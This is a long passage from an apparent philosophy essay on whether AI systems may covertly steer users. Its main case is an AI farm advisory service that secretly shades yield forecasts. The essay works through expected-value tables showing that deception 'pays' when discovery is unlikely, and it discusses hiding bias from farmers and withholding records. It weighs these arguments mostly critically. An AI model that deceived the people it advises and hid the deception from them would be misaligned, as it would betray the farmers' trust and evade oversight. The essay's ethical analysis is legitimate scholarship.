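We can use invented figures to show how the premises fit together. Of the 10,000 farms, 3,000 switch crops each season when given honest advice with a full explanation, and 6,000 switch when given shaded forecasts. Each switch brings a net gain of $1,000 a season, counting everyone affected. Honest advice therefore produces $3 million a season and shading produces $6 million, so secrecy adds $3 million.

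If farmers discover the shading, they stop trusting the service, at a cost of $20 million. They would lose about as much by ignoring honest advice for six or seven seasons, at $3 million a season. If *p* is the chance of discovery in a season, secrecy saves money on average as long as $20 million × *p* is less than $3 million, or *p* is below 15 percent.

| Chance of discovery per season | Expected cost of discovery | Expected net gain from secrecy |
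|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.2 million | $2.8 million |
| 5% | $1 million | $2 million |
| 10% | $2 million | $1 million |
| 15% | $3 million | $0 |
| 20% | $4 million | −$1 million |

A 15 percent limit allows a lot of risk. If the chance of discovery is 14 percent a season, farmers will more likely than not discover the shading within five seasons, yet secrecy is still worth $200,000 more a season.

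By this calculation, deception becomes easier to justify as an AI gets better at hiding it. A system with a 20 percent chance of discovery should be honest, while one with a 1 percent chance should deceive, even if both would send the farmers the same false figure. Cutting the chance of discovery from 10 percent to 5 percent also saves an expected $1 million a season, so it would be worth spending almost that much on concealment. The service might vary the shading so that someone with many years of records couldn't detect a consistent bias, or it might stop releasing the records.

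A consequentialist could answer that skill often affects what a person may do. A surgeon who loses few patients may attempt an operation that a worse surgeon should refuse. But the surgeon's skill makes the operation safer for the patient, who can ask about the surgeon's record and decide whether to take the risk. The service's skill at hiding its steering protects its own reputation, and the farmers can't ask about that skill while the steering stays secret.

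The better reply is that the sum leaves out some harms. If being deceived is as bad for each of the 10,000 farmers as losing $300 a season, that harm cancels the $3 million gain, however well the AI hides the deception. Preference utilitarians can count this harm, though Sidgwick could not. The damage from discovery may also grow the longer the deception lasts. At a 5 percent chance of discovery, secrecy does more harm than good on average once that damage exceeds $60 million.

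The chance of discovery would also be hard to know. The interviewer in Caplan's post, Joe Walker, says that the noble lies he can think of all backfired on the liar, and suggests that the successful ones may have stayed hidden. When he asks Singer for a historical example of one that worked, Singer can't think of one offhand and mentions the invasion of Iraq as one that went badly wrong. If successful deceptions leave no record, a steerer can't learn from the known cases how often deception succeeds or how much harm undiscovered deceptions do.

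### Acts, rules and dispositions

The calculation above applies act consequentialism, which judges each act by its own results. Rule consequentialism judges acts by the set of rules that would have the best results if people generally accepted it. An AI system may make the same kind of decision thousands of times, so it is natural to ask which rule would have the best results.

Suppose 100 advisory services work in 100 regions, and all follow the rule "shade the forecast whenever the expected gain exceeds the expected cost". If discovery in one region also costs each of the other 99 regions $1 million in lost trust, the total cost of discovery rises from $20 million to $119 million. Secrecy is then worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is below about 2.5 percent. An act consequentialist should count this wider damage too, but a service that considers only its own region could easily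 miss it.

Brad Hooker, a rule consequentialist, condemns Sidgwick's kind of secrecy as paternalistic duplicity that is wrong even when it does the most good. In *Publicity in morality* (Hooker, 2010), he also argues that moral rules must be suitable for public acceptance. But his theory lets people break the ordinary rules to prevent a disaster, and de Lazari-Radek and Singer argue that this exception permits secrecy after all.

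They imagine an army whose soldiers can reliably follow only one simple rule, to stay at their posts until ordered to retreat. When the enemy attacks, one exceptionally intelligent soldier sees that resistance is useless and escapes. A television reporter later asks why he didn't stay with his comrades. He has to make up a story, because if he says that he broke the rule to avoid a disaster, other soldiers will start abandoning their posts at the first sign of danger and the country will lose its defence.

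De Lazari-Radek and Singer conclude that the two theories differ only marginally in practice, because Hooker may count even one person's death as a disaster, and act consequentialists also have good reasons to avoid secrecy for modest gains. The theories could still differ in the farm case. An extra $1,000 per farm is not a disaster, so Hooker's exception wouldn't allow the shading, but an act consequentialist who trusted the figures and put the chance of discovery at 1 percent would have to approve of it.

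R. M. Hare offered another way to combine rules and outcomes in *Moral Thinking* (1981). At what he called the intuitive level, people follow simple principles, such as not deceiving others, without working out the consequences each time. At the critical level, they use consequences to decide which principles to live by and what to do when principles conflict. In the interview with Walker, Singer gives an everyday example of the intuitive level. If a stranger asks the way to the station, you just tell him, without calculating whether a lie would do more good.

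Eggleston (2013), in *Rejecting the Publicity Condition*, explains why people who always calculate consequences would probably do worse by their own standard. They would spend too much time calculating and often predict wrongly. They would also deceive themselves, like someone who cheats on his taxes to buy a huge television and reasons that the purchase will stimulate the economy. And they would miss out on cooperation that depends on honesty and keeping promises.

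Not all of these reasons apply to AI. Computers calculate quickly, and a forecasting system doesn't want a television, though its training might reward it for finding that shading is justified. Loss of trust matters just as much, and so does error, whatever one thinks of an AI's ability to judge outcomes. Suppose a system finds 100 occasions on which it expects deception to do good. It is right on 90 of them, gaining $2 million each time, and wrong on the other 10, losing $20 million each time. It gains $180 million in total and loses $200 million, so a system that never deceived anyone would do $20 million better, even though it would pass up a real gain on 90 of the 100 occasions.

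This gives a consequentialist reason to build AI systems with a firm disposition against covert steering, even if some covert steering would do good. One could defend OpenAI's rule against steering users to serve an assistant's own agenda this way. But this reason depends on how often the system is wrong. If it were right 95 times out of 100, deception would gain $190 million and lose $100 million. Hare imagined an "archangel" with superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses, who would not need intuitive principles. This argument for making an AI honest would weaken as the AI came closer to being an archangel.

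A system with a firm disposition to be honest will sometimes act wrongly by the standard of act consequentialism. De Lazari-Radek and Singer discuss someone who was taught never to lie and refuses to, even to save an innocent person's life. They leave open whether we should judge him by the rule he was taught or by the result, but they say that praising or blaming him is itself an act to be judged by its consequences. Hooker notes that, under act consequentialism, it may also be right to blame or even punish someone for the act that did the most good. So even if the service was right to shade its forecasts, a regulator who found out might be right to fine it, to deter others who would do it badly.

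### The interrogator and the hidden bomb

People who reject premise 1 can still think that outcomes sometimes justify covert steering. Most people would say that Irving, the interrogator, should manipulate Tonya into revealing where her bomb is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the view that manipulation is wrong whatever the consequences as just as unappealing as Kant's notorious position on lying.

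The encyclopedia treats a more complex view, close to one that Marcia Baron has defended, as perhaps the most plausible. Some manipulation isn't wrong at all, such as playing on an audience's emotions in a drama or misdirecting an opponent in a game. Other manipulation is pro tanto wrong, but may still be justified if there is no less wrongful way to prevent some great harm. Applied to covert steering, this gives three conditions:

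1. The steering must prevent a grave harm.
2. No open method would prevent it.
3. The steerer must use the least deception that will work.

These conditions are much stricter than the consequentialist's premises. In the farm case, open advice persuades 3,000 farms and shading moves 6,000, which satisfies premise 3, that open steering would achieve less. But it doesn't show that open methods have failed, because the service or the government could still limit water use or pay farmers to switch, and they have all winter to try. Irving, by contrast, has already given Tonya reasons, without success, and the bomb is about to go off.

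An extra $3 million a season does not amount to preventing a grave harm either, if it consists of $1,000 gains on 3,000 farms. A consequentialist adds the gains up. Many non-consequentialists doubt that small benefits to many people can be added together to justify a serious wrong, though they disagree about where the limits lie. The encyclopedia suggests that Tonya's evil intention might itself count in favour of manipulating her, apart from the lives this saves, but a farmer choosing what to plant has no such intention.

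The other invented cases also fail. A trading system that smooths small movements in the grain price prevents only an inconvenience, except perhaps in a panic that threatens people's food supply. The drafting assistant fails the second condition most clearly. Officials read its papers to weigh arguments, so if it has good reasons for preferring a rule, it can put them in the paper.

An emergency could bring the farm case closer to the bomb case. Suppose the aquifer is also a town's only source of drinking water and will fail this year unless 5,000 farms switch. Open advice has persuaded only 3,000, and there is no time to pass a law or arrange payments. Shaded forecasts might then meet the first two conditions. To meet the third, the service would have to shade the figures only enough to get the other 2,000 farms to switch, rather than aim for 6,000 in total. It would also have to return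 to honest forecasts as soon as the government could limit water use openly.

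## Must a justification be one that could be made public?

Suppose the advisory service in the drinking-water emergency adopts a written rule that it will shade the forecasts only when the town's supply would otherwise fail, only as far as necessary, and only until the government can limit water use. If the service publishes the rule, farmers will distrust every low forecast in a dry year, and the shading will stop working just when the town needs it. Many philosophers think this counts against the rule itself. They accept some version of the publicity condition, which requires that a moral principle or policy could be publicly known and still work. Anyone who defends covert steering has to reject this condition or show that the steering meets it.

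### Three versions of the condition

Eggleston distinguishes three versions. The weakest rules out only self-effacing theories. A moral theory is self-effacing if circumstances could arise in which it would require everyone it applies to not to accept it. Suppose people who set out to maximise happiness always ended up making one another miserable. Act utilitarianism, which requires people to do whatever produces the most happiness, would then require all of them to come to believe something else.

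A stricter version rejects esoteric theories, meaning any theory that could require even one person not to accept it. Sidgwick's utilitarianism fails this test because he thought a few enlightened people could safely hold it while others should keep to ordinary morality.

The strictest version comes from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls asks us to choose principles on the assumption that everyone will know them and know that everyone else accepts them. The second condition can exclude a principle that everyone already accepts. Suppose everyone in a country privately thinks that doctors may lie to comfort the dying, but assumes that nobody else agrees. Patients believe their doctors, so the lies give comfort, but only as long as people don't discover that they all accept the principle.

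A theory that fails the weakest version also fails the other two. Most theories that people call indirect don't fail any of the three just because they are indirect. Cholbi (2021), in *What's wrong with esoteric morality*, points out that Hare's two-level view has people decide by simple rules but, unlike an esoteric theory, doesn't require anyone to be ignorant of why those rules are good.

### A secret theory and a secret act

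All three versions concern who may accept a moral theory, but covert steering needn't hide a theory. The forecasting service could publish act consequentialism and the arguments for it on its home page, and conceal only that it lowered this year's figure by 0.2 tonnes. People often keep secrets that publicly known principles allow. Everyone knows that friends plan surprise parties, and hardly anyone objects, though each party depends on one person not knowing about it.

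But people can reason from a principle to the acts it supports. De Lazari-Radek and Singer mention a medical ethics textbook, written by Charles McFadden from a Roman Catholic viewpoint, which advises doctors and nurses on how to answer a feverish patient whom the truth would alarm. They may tell him that his temperature is normal today, while silently adding that it is normal for someone in his condition. Any patient could buy the book, and one who had read it would learn nothing from hearing that his temperature was normal.

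Farmers could reason in the same way. If they know that the service does whatever has the best outcome, and that the region is short of water, they can work out which way it would shade its forecasts. The shading stays secret only as long as they can't or don't work this out. A company that relied on the consequentialist argument for shading would therefore soon have a reason to hide the argument too. So the dispute over secret theories matters to the farm case after all.

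### Objections to secret moralities

The philosopher Kurt Baier wrote that "'Esoteric morality' is a contradiction in terms". Bernard Gert similarly holds that everyone judged by a moral system must be able to understand it. On this view, a secret code could be a strategy or a religion but not a morality.

Samuel Scheffler replies, and Eggleston agrees, that a definition can't settle the matter. If we reserve the word "morality" for public codes, we can still ask whether to follow morality or consequentialist principles, which was the original question. De Lazari-Radek and Singer add that the definition rules out a question anyone might need to ask, namely whether to do something that will have good results only if it stays secret. They still keep one common test of a moral judgement: anyone who acts in secret must accept that others may do the same in relevantly similar circumstances. The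 company behind the shaded forecasts, for instance, would have to accept that a weather bureau may secretly shade the data it sells to the company if that does enough good.

Rawls himself doesn't rely on a definition. He says only that publicity seems a reasonable requirement for principles, and that we should judge it by the whole theory it belongs to. But as Scheffler says, a consequentialist can reply that the requirement doesn't seem reasonable to her.

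Williams uses the phrase "Government House utilitarianism" to object morally that those who hold the true theory treat everyone else as people to be managed. Others call the arrangement elitist, paternalistic or manipulative. According to Cholbi, a consequentialist can admit that elitism and deception usually do harm, and so are usually wrong, while denying that they are always wrong. Someone who thinks they are wrong in themselves will find this a poor answer, but her objection now relies on a moral view that the consequentialist rejects, and secrecy no longer adds much to it.

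Williams also tried to show that nobody should believe utilitarianism. If it is true, then given some plausible facts about people, it is better that they not believe it, and if it is false, it is also better that they not believe it. Eggleston replies that "better" means more useful in the first case and more accurate in the second. A belief can be accurate but harmful to hold, just as an accurate map can be harmful to give to an invading army.

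It also seems unfair to hold people to the true standard if it is secret, because they will break it without knowing that it exists. Cholbi thinks a consequentialist can easily answer this objection, because there is usually no point in blaming a person who followed the rules she had learned. The farmer's complaint is different, since nobody blames him for planting the thirsty crop. He objects that the service decided what he would give up and didn't tell him that there was anything to decide.

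One might instead appeal to people's duties as believers. The Victorian mathematician W. K. Clifford condemned anyone who protects a belief by avoiding the books and people that might unsettle it. Extended to other people's beliefs, his principle forbids hiding evidence from them, and the farm service goes further by supplying false evidence. Cholbi denies that the principle is absolute. We sometimes ought to leave evidence alone to protect someone's privacy, for example, so a moral reason can override a duty about evidence. A consequentialist will claim that saving an aquifer is such a reason.

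### Hooker on rules and blame

Hooker's *Publicity in morality*, his 2010 reply to de Lazari-Radek and Singer, explains that under the publicity condition, moral rules must be suitable for people to know widely and recognise explicitly, teach to children, use to guide both conduct and reactions to conduct, and use to justify themselves to others. The reply also notes that under act consequentialism, the question of whether an act was wrong and the question of whether to punish it can have different answers.

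Hooker (2016) developed this into a fuller argument in *Wrongness, Evolutionary Debunking, Public Rules*. De Lazari-Radek and Singer had already agreed that society should teach public rules against acts such as lying and stealing, and that people should normally decide by those rules. They had also agreed that it is hard to see what good could come of blaming anyone who follows the best way of deciding. Yet they had written that someone who rightly breaks a rule in secret should meet a hostile reaction if the breach is discovered, because otherwise people would conclude that the rule no longer held.

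Hooker objects that this separates blame from what a person has done. Farmers who are furious when they discover the shading think the service's conduct deserves their anger. De Lazari-Radek and Singer can say that the anger is useful, and even that the farmers ought to express it, but they must add that the service may have done nothing wrong. Hooker thinks blame is fitting only if an act was wrong, and usually fitting if it was. So if public rules determine when blame is fitting, they also largely determine which acts are wrong.

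De Lazari-Radek and Singer could avoid the conclusion by defining a wrong act as one that we have decisive reason not to do. Hooker replies that someone who prefers strawberry sorbet to toffee sorbet, and whose choice affects nobody else, has decisive reason not to choose the toffee, but choosing it wouldn't be morally wrong.

How much this proves depends on whether our convictions about blame are evidence. De Lazari-Radek and Singer can explain them away. They say readers should feel that something is wrong with esoteric morality, because a public that felt otherwise would behave worse. This explanation may be correct, but it would apply whether or not esoteric morality were defensible, so it gives us no reason to accept esoteric morality.

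Hooker's position has a gap that matters for AI. Critics asked him to imagine a million people who can follow only very simple rules and one genius who can follow much better ones. In an earlier book he said the genius should follow the same rules as everyone else unless a disaster threatened. In the 2016 article he concedes that a single shared code is less compelling when people differ so much in intelligence, and says rule utilitarians have been asking what morality requires of someone roughly as intelligent as most others. A company that thought its system was far better than people at judging outcomes could claim that Hooker's argument doesn't cover the system. But however intelligent the system is, the farmers can still understand a rule against false forecasts, and can still be justly angry when the service breaks it.

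### Cholbi's argument from benefits and burdens

Cholbi thinks all of the usual objections to esoteric morality either fail or assume what they set out to prove. He offers one that he hopes even a consequentialist would have to accept, because it concerns evidence instead of respect or fairness. It runs roughly as follows:

1. People who live under a moral theory receive benefits and bear burdens because of it.
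2. The theory is justified only if that allocation of benefits and burdens is justified.
3. The people who receive the benefits and bear the burdens have evidence about their weight that nobody else can fully supply.
4. So nobody can justify the allocation without consulting those people.
5. The allocation depends on the rest of the theory, so consulting them about it properly means letting them judge the whole.
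6. Therefore, nobody can justify the theory while hiding it from people who live under it.

Cholbi gives two reasons for step 3. First, how heavy a burden is depends partly on how it feels. If two people lose the same job, the one who feels the loss more is usually worse off. Second, some experiences are hard to value from outside. Cholbi borrows an example from the philosopher L. A. Paul, who argues that people without children can't know what being a parent will be like for them, however many parents they ask. Similarly, a forecasting service could calculate to the dollar what a farmer would earn by switching crops, but it would be much harder to calculate what ploughing up the crop his parents grew means to him.

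He doesn't claim that people are always right about their own burdens. Dickens's Scrooge, for example, wrongly thinks that ordinary decency is far too great a burden on him. But to show that he is wrong, we have to give reasons against his testimony, which means listening to it first.

Step 5 is the hardest to defend. The service could survey farmers about what they would lose by switching, including what they feel about their family's crop, and then slant the forecasts without mentioning the plan. Cholbi recognizes this difficulty and answers that if farmers reject a proposed set of burdens, there are many ways to change the theory behind it, such as revising its account of what is valuable or requiring people to do only enough good instead of the most good. But farmers have views about these things too. Once the service has admitted that their judgement counts on burdens, it can ignore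 their judgement on everything else only by calling it unreasonable.

The service could also reply that it respects the farmers' judgement but can't ask for it without ruining the plan. That would be a practical reason for silence and wouldn't imply that farmers are foolish. But it wouldn't justify the shading, because one of the burdens is being deceived by an adviser one relies on, and the service can safely ask about that. It could survey farmers on whether they would mind a forecaster misleading them for a good cause, without revealing that any forecaster was doing so. If most said they would mind a great deal, the service would have to include that in its calculation. If it never asked, then by Cholbi's standard it wouldn't know whether the calculation favoured shading.

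Cholbi's argument is therefore stronger evidence against secret steering than its official conclusion suggests. But that evidence has to be weighed and doesn't amount to a prohibition, and farmers might answer that they wouldn't mind being steered secretly.

### Eggleston's case against the condition

Eggleston thinks we should reject even the weakest version of the publicity condition. He has two arguments.

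The first objection is that the publicity condition begs the question. People can't decide to accept or stop accepting a theory, as they can decide not to steal a bicycle. They can only do things that lead to a change of mind, such as setting up schools, going to church or reading certain books. So a theory that requires people not to accept it really requires some ordinary act that will have this effect. The publicity condition rejects theories for requiring such acts, but whether such acts are ever right is one of the questions a moral theory is supposed to answer.

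His other argument is that almost every moral theory fails the condition. Some theories require people to prevent disasters when they can do so with little sacrifice. If a blackmailer were going to blow up a city unless you broadcast a film that would persuade everyone who saw it to give up such a theory, the theory would require you to broadcast it, even though nobody would accept the theory afterwards. The example can be far-fetched because the condition excludes a theory if such circumstances could possibly arise. The condition also excludes Kant's theory. Someone might have to choose between lying and doing something that would cause all rational beings to abandon Kant's theory, and if lying is always wrong, she must do the latter.

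A theory could meet the publicity condition only if it made people's continued belief in it more important than anything else, including their lives. No sensible theory does that, so Eggleston concludes that only unreasonable theories can meet the condition.

Cholbi replies that people who openly accept a theory might agree that some of them should stop using it to avoid a disaster. He compares this to a constitution that lets a president suspend some of its provisions in a crisis. This works if the people still believe the theory while setting it aside. In Eggleston's cases they stop believing it, and nobody is left who could decide to bring it back. Eggleston seems to be right about those cases.

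They have little to do with farming, however. Eggleston allows that his arguments concern what could happen in principle, and that a condition about the actual world might be useful. He quotes David Brink, who thinks a moral theory is less plausible if it would violate publicity in the actual world, but not if it would do so only in a hypothetical situation. By this weaker standard, a justification that requires secrecy every spring is much harder to defend than one that requires it only in an imagined case of blackmail.

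Followers of Kant may still insist on the stronger standard, that you must be able to give the justification face to face to the person affected. You can't tell a farmer why you are deceiving him and go on deceiving him. Eggleston grants that a strict Kantian can accept never making an exception. He is writing for people who find a publicity requirement appealing but haven't noticed that it allows no exceptions.

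### Testing policies instead of theories

Kant proposed a publicity test for particular policies in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795). He held that actions affecting other people's rights are unjust if their maxim, the principle behind them, is incompatible with being made public. To apply the test, you imagine announcing your maxim and ask whether the announcement would defeat your purpose or turn everyone against you. A state that plans to seize a smaller neighbour at the first chance could hardly announce this, because the neighbour would arm itself and look for allies.

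Kant didn't think that passing the test proves a policy just, because a ruler too powerful to be stopped may have no need to hide his plans. Even as a test of injustice, it gives some surprising results. Kant used it to argue that rebellion is always wrong because rebels can't announce their intentions in advance, which Eggleston notes is a strong conclusion. A resistance movement against a dictator may have to meet in secret because of his brutality, so its secrecy needn't mean that its cause is unjust.

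In *Nudge* (2008), Thaler and Sunstein adapted Rawls's idea into a rule for officials. A government should not adopt a policy that it would be unable or unwilling to defend publicly to its citizens. This differs from Kant's test, which requires that the policy survive being announced. Automatic enrolment in a pension scheme passes both tests. A government can explain that it enrols people because many never get round to joining, and most people who hear the explanation will probably stay enrolled.

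Officials might be sure that they could defend a nudge in public and still never disclose it. Nobody then checks whether they were right, and the people who most want the policy are the ones predicting how the public would respond. What counts as a defence is also unclear. If officials only need to have something to say, almost any policy passes the test, but if they need to convince the people affected, they are guessing at the reaction of people they have chosen not to ask.

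Disclosure can be more or less specific. Police forces say that they use unmarked cars, but not which cars they are. Drivers know about the policy and can campaign against it, which makes this different from a police force using unmarked cars and denying it. Announcing the policy does the police no harm and may even help them, because drivers who think any car could be a police car have a reason to slow down near all of them.

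The shaded forecasts can't be defended in the same way. If the service announced that it shades the figure for half of the farms, chosen at random, and kept the list private, the steering would fail. Suppose the honest estimate is 8.0 tonnes for every farm and the service lowers it by 0.2 for half of them. Each farmer has an even chance of receiving a shaded figure, so a sensible farmer will add 0.1 to the figure he receives. Those who receive 7.8 will expect 7.9, which is too low, and those who receive 8.0 will expect 8.1, which is too high. The average expectation is then 8.0, just as if the service had told everyone the truth. Unlike unmarked cars, which work because drivers know about them, the shading changes farmers' average expectation only if they don't know how much of it there is.

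### The tests applied to the three cases

| | Would it still work if announced in full? | Could its operators defend it to those affected? | Would a general announcement leave it working? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shaded forecasts** | No | Not in ordinary seasons | No |
| **Smoothing the grain price** | Probably | Probably | Yes |
| **Slanted ministry papers** | Perhaps | No | Perhaps |

The forecasts are the hardest case to justify publicly. If the service said "we report 7.8 when we expect 8.0", farmers would add the 0.2 back. The service would also struggle to defend the practice to them, because they would ask why it hadn't explained the water shortage or asked the government to limit pumping. In the drinking-water emergency it would have a better defence, but could give it only afterwards. It could promise to publish everything it had done once the town was safe. Farmers could then judge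 the decision and demand compensation, which permanent secrecy would prevent. But publishing would also make the same trick much less likely to work in the next drought.

The grain trader's program could be made public more easily than one might expect. Governments have often run buffer stocks under publicly known rules, buying grain when it is cheap and selling it when it is expensive. Announcing the program could even help, because traders who expect a dip to be brief will buy during it. The program could keep its individual orders private, much as police keep their list of cars private. But if the smoothing works just as well in the open, its good results can't justify hiding it. Whoever runs the program needs another reason for secrecy. Preventing other traders from exploiting a predictable buyer is one such reason, but it would justify hiding only the orders, not the program's existence.

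The drafting assistant shows how Kant's test differs from Thaler and Sunstein's. It lists a very harsh rule first to make the next one look moderate, and officials who knew this might still find the next one moderate. In Klenk's example, Zaire understood exactly what the baby advertisements were doing, and they worked on her anyway. The slant could therefore still work after being announced, and it would then pass Kant's test, as the overwhelmingly powerful ruler does. But it fails Thaler and Sunstein's test. The assistant's operators could defend recommending a rule or listing the options in order of cost, but it is hard to see how they could defend to officials an order chosen to make them misjudge the options. Thaler and Sunstein similarly reject subliminal advertising, even if a government announces that it is using it, because people still can't see it at work and so can't monitor it.

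### What AI developers' documents ask for

Two leading AI companies have written rules on this for their own models. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new version of *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behaviour it wants from its Claude models and which it says plays a crucial role in their training. The document includes a test close to Thaler and Sunstein's: if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong.

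Under this test, reluctance to disclose an influence is a warning sign, but the model doesn't have to disclose every influence. That seems sensible for a system that chooses the order of its sentences thousands of times a day. If a drafting assistant put the cheapest option first for convenience, it could freely say so to an official who asked. But if it put the harsh rule first so that the other options looked mild, an honest answer would spoil the effect.

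Every test of what someone could defend has a weakness, because the party doing the influencing also applies the test. A model whose training had led it to judge covert steering harmless might show no reluctance, and the test would give no warning. The surgeon in De Lazari-Radek and Singer's example, though sure he was right to kill one patient to save four, would at least know that he couldn't tell anyone.

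The rule in OpenAI's *Model Spec* against covertly pursuing goals relies more on actual disclosure, which an outsider could check. But the disclosure may go only to a developer, so a model can satisfy the rule while the user knows nothing. Anthropic's test concerns the person whose decision the model is influencing, but it depends only on what the model would be comfortable telling her. Neither rule, as worded, guarantees that a farmer using a forecasting tool built on one of these models would learn that his figures had been skewed, although both documents have other rules against deceiving users.

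Publishing such documents partly meets Rawls's version of the condition, because users can read the principles a company wants its models to follow and know that other users can read them too. Anthropic gives a more practical reason, that readers can then tell which of Claude's behaviours the company intended. If a model trained under a public rule against hidden influence started shading forecasts, the company couldn't claim that it intended this. But a published rule doesn't help anyone notice the shading in the first place.

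## What is wrong with covert steering if people end up better off?

Suppose that in version A of the farm case, the farmer discovers after ten years that the advisory service understated the yield of his old crop every spring. He also finds that switching crops has earned him an extra $900 a season. He may still be angry, and most people would think the service owed him an explanation. If they are right, steering can be wrong even when it doesn't harm the person steered.

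In the debate about nudges, too, showing that a well-meant nudge helped people doesn't end disagreement about whether it was wrongly manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports few, if any, defences of the view that manipulation is wrong only when and because it harms its target, though it also states that harm makes manipulation worse.

Someone who does hold that view could explain the farmer's anger as a habit. Most people who trick us gain at our expense, so we learn to resent tricks, even the rare one that helps us. This may be partly true, but a habit can have good reasons behind it, and we should look for them before dismissing this one.

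Noggle suggests that manipulation is bad because it leads people into mistakes, and mistakes are bad. But suppose two farmers wrongly believe that the crop yields 7.8 tonnes, one because he misread his notes and the other because he trusted the service. They have made the same mistake with the same results, yet only the second has a complaint against anybody. The encyclopedia raises a similar worry, that people often experience manipulation as a violation and not merely as a mistake.

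Sunstein condemns manipulation on two grounds. His welfarist ground is that it displaces the choices of the people affected, which matters if they usually choose better for themselves than others would. We can set that aside here by assuming that the steering helps. His Kantian ground is that manipulation deprives people of agency, insults their dignity and fails to respect their autonomy. This would apply to helpful steering too, but it combines several complaints, and some may be valid even if others are not.

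### Autonomy

Autonomy means governing one's own life by one's own values and reasoning. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that manipulation perverts the way a person reaches decisions, even though it leaves her options alone. Building on his work, Martins Fritzen (2023), in *AI-Nudging and Individual Autonomy*, argues that manipulating people is wrong because it interferes with their ability to set, revise and pursue their own goals. The argument can be put in three steps:

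1. People are entitled to run their lives by their own reasoning.
2. Manipulation damages that reasoning, even when it removes no options.
3. So manipulation wrongs people even when it gets them something better.

The philosopher Sarah Buss disputes both premises. Against the second, she argues that a manipulator doesn't take away the target's ability to choose and usually depends on it. The forecasting service, for instance, needs the farmer to compare the crops and pick one. Against the first, she denies that an autonomous person would reject all manipulation. People in love flatter each other, hide their faults and play hard to get, and many wouldn't want a courtship without any of this. Buss concludes that our duty not to manipulate or deceive one another "has relatively little to do with the value of autonomy".

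Her second point shows that autonomous people would accept some manipulation, but not that they would accept every kind. A farmer can enjoy a forecaster's charm without accepting false figures from him. People who are courting also know roughly what kind of manipulation to expect, and they can use it themselves.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers defenders of autonomy a reply to her first point. People with false beliefs about how to reach their goals can still choose, but they are less able to achieve what they have chosen. This reply works well for cases of harmful deception but badly for version A, where the farmer wants a higher income and the false figure gets him one.

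A better reply separates achieving a goal from being in charge of how you pursue it. Martins Fritzen borrows the philosopher Gerald Dworkin's idea that an autonomous person can ask whether she accepts the reasons she is acting on. The farmer thinks he is switching because the old crop yields 7.8 tonnes. He can ask himself whether that is a good reason, and if the figure is true, he will correctly answer that it is. But he can't ask whether he accepts the real explanation, which is that the service picked that number to make him switch.

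The damage also spreads to decisions that the service never meant to influence and may not even know about. Suppose a neighbour offers to rent the farmer a wet field that suits only the thirsty crop. At the true yield of 8.0 tonnes, he would make $40 a hectare after paying the rent. If the crop sells for $300 a tonne, understating the yield by 0.2 tonnes makes him expect a loss of $20 a hectare instead, so he refuses.

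This is a loss of what *Autonomy by design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) calls domain-specific autonomy, the ability to govern oneself within an area of skill. It consists of skilled competence, which is the ability to make informed judgements in that area, and the ability to form values and preferences that are really one's own. Drawing on cases from medicine, finance and education, the paper argues that AI advice can erode this autonomy when users have no reliable sign that the advice has failed, and when their values shift without their noticing. Both dangers exist in the farm case. Bad weather hides the shading, and a farmer who reads low figures for ten years may come to think his parents' crop is foolish to grow.

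But manipulation can sometimes support a person's autonomy. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, Tonya has freely decided to leave an abusive partner and is now tempted to go back. Irving manipulates her into keeping her resolution. He seems to be defending her decision against a passing weakness, and few people would say he acted wrongly on balance. Yet an honest way of helping her would have been better, which suggests that something still counted against the manipulation. That is hard to explain if manipulation is wrong only because it undermines autonomy.

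One could deny that anything counted against Irving's act. Or one could say that he reduced Tonya's autonomy for an evening to protect it for years, so the short-term loss counts against his act and the long-term gain justifies it. The second answer seems right to me as far as it goes, but it treats autonomy as a quantity that a manipulator may reduce now to increase later.

Some philosophers reject that trade even when the same person gains and loses. The example also depends on a decision Tonya had already made. A farmer who had decided to give up the thirsty crop but kept putting it off would be in her position, but most of the 10,000 farmers have made no such decision for the service to protect.

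An advisory system could also wrongly conclude that someone else has already manipulated the people it advises. The writer Sarah Skwire criticised two economists for concluding too quickly that marketers had manipulated poorer consumers, who may simply have wanted different things. If the system assumed that anyone still growing the thirsty crop must have fallen for the seed company's advertising, it could describe its own shading as restoring the farmers' autonomy.

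### Treating people as means

Perhaps the farmer objects less to the effect on his reasoning than to how the service used it. The philosopher Claudia Mills wrote that a manipulator cares about reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers", so a bad reason will do if it moves the person. This recalls Kant's rule against treating people merely as means. However, Kant's account of rational agency can seem to allow only unemotional argument as a decent way to influence people, which would make a friend's heartfelt plea wrong.

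Massimo Renzo's version avoids this problem. He agrees with Buss that the target goes on reasoning, but he thinks the wrong lies in how the manipulator uses that reasoning. A manipulator uses your ability to think about what to do, much as a thief uses your car, so that, in Renzo's words, "our practical agency is coopted by the manipulator and turned against itself". The service can't plant the fields itself, so it relies on the farmer to compare crops, and the more carefully he does this, the more reliably a false figure will influence his choice.

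An honest salesman also relies on his customer's reasoning to earn a commission. Renzo can reply that the salesman lets the customer use that reasoning to work out what he has reason to do. The service impairs the farmer's reasoning about which crop to plant, even when the farmer ends up with the right one.

Helpful manipulation looks like a harder case for Renzo, because the end seems to belong to the target. Irving wants Tonya to stay away from her abuser, and on reflection she wants that too. Renzo answers that the manipulator has made the other person's success his own end and doesn't treat her as free to decide whether to pursue it, or how: "I am still imposing my end on you". But a friend who tells Tonya the truth, unasked, has also made her success his end, without imposing anything on her. Unlike Irving, he leaves her free to decide how to pursue it. So in helpful cases, Renzo's argument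 depends on a claim about the target's freedom to decide, which brings it close to the autonomy argument that Buss attacked.

Still, his account explains why farmers can object even if the shading didn't change their decisions, which the autonomy argument leaves unclear. Most of the farmers who gave up the thirsty crop in the first season of shading would have done so anyway, so it is hard to say that the shading changed how they ran their lives. But the service sent every farmer the same false figure in order to influence their reasoning, so all of them can object to the attempt.

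The grain-trading program is less clearly a case of using people. Joel Rudinow described a malingerer who pretends to be suicidal so that a police officer will take him to a psychiatric ward. The psychiatrist sees through the act, but hospital rules force her to admit him. The malingerer fooled the officer but only arranged the psychiatrist's circumstances. Growers who respond to a smoothed price are somewhere between the officer and the psychiatrist. The price is real and they can sell at it, but they misunderstand what it means. And if the program's only goal is a steady price, it can succeed however the growers reason, so their changed decisions are a side effect and not the means of reaching that goal.

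### The right that a false forecast infringes

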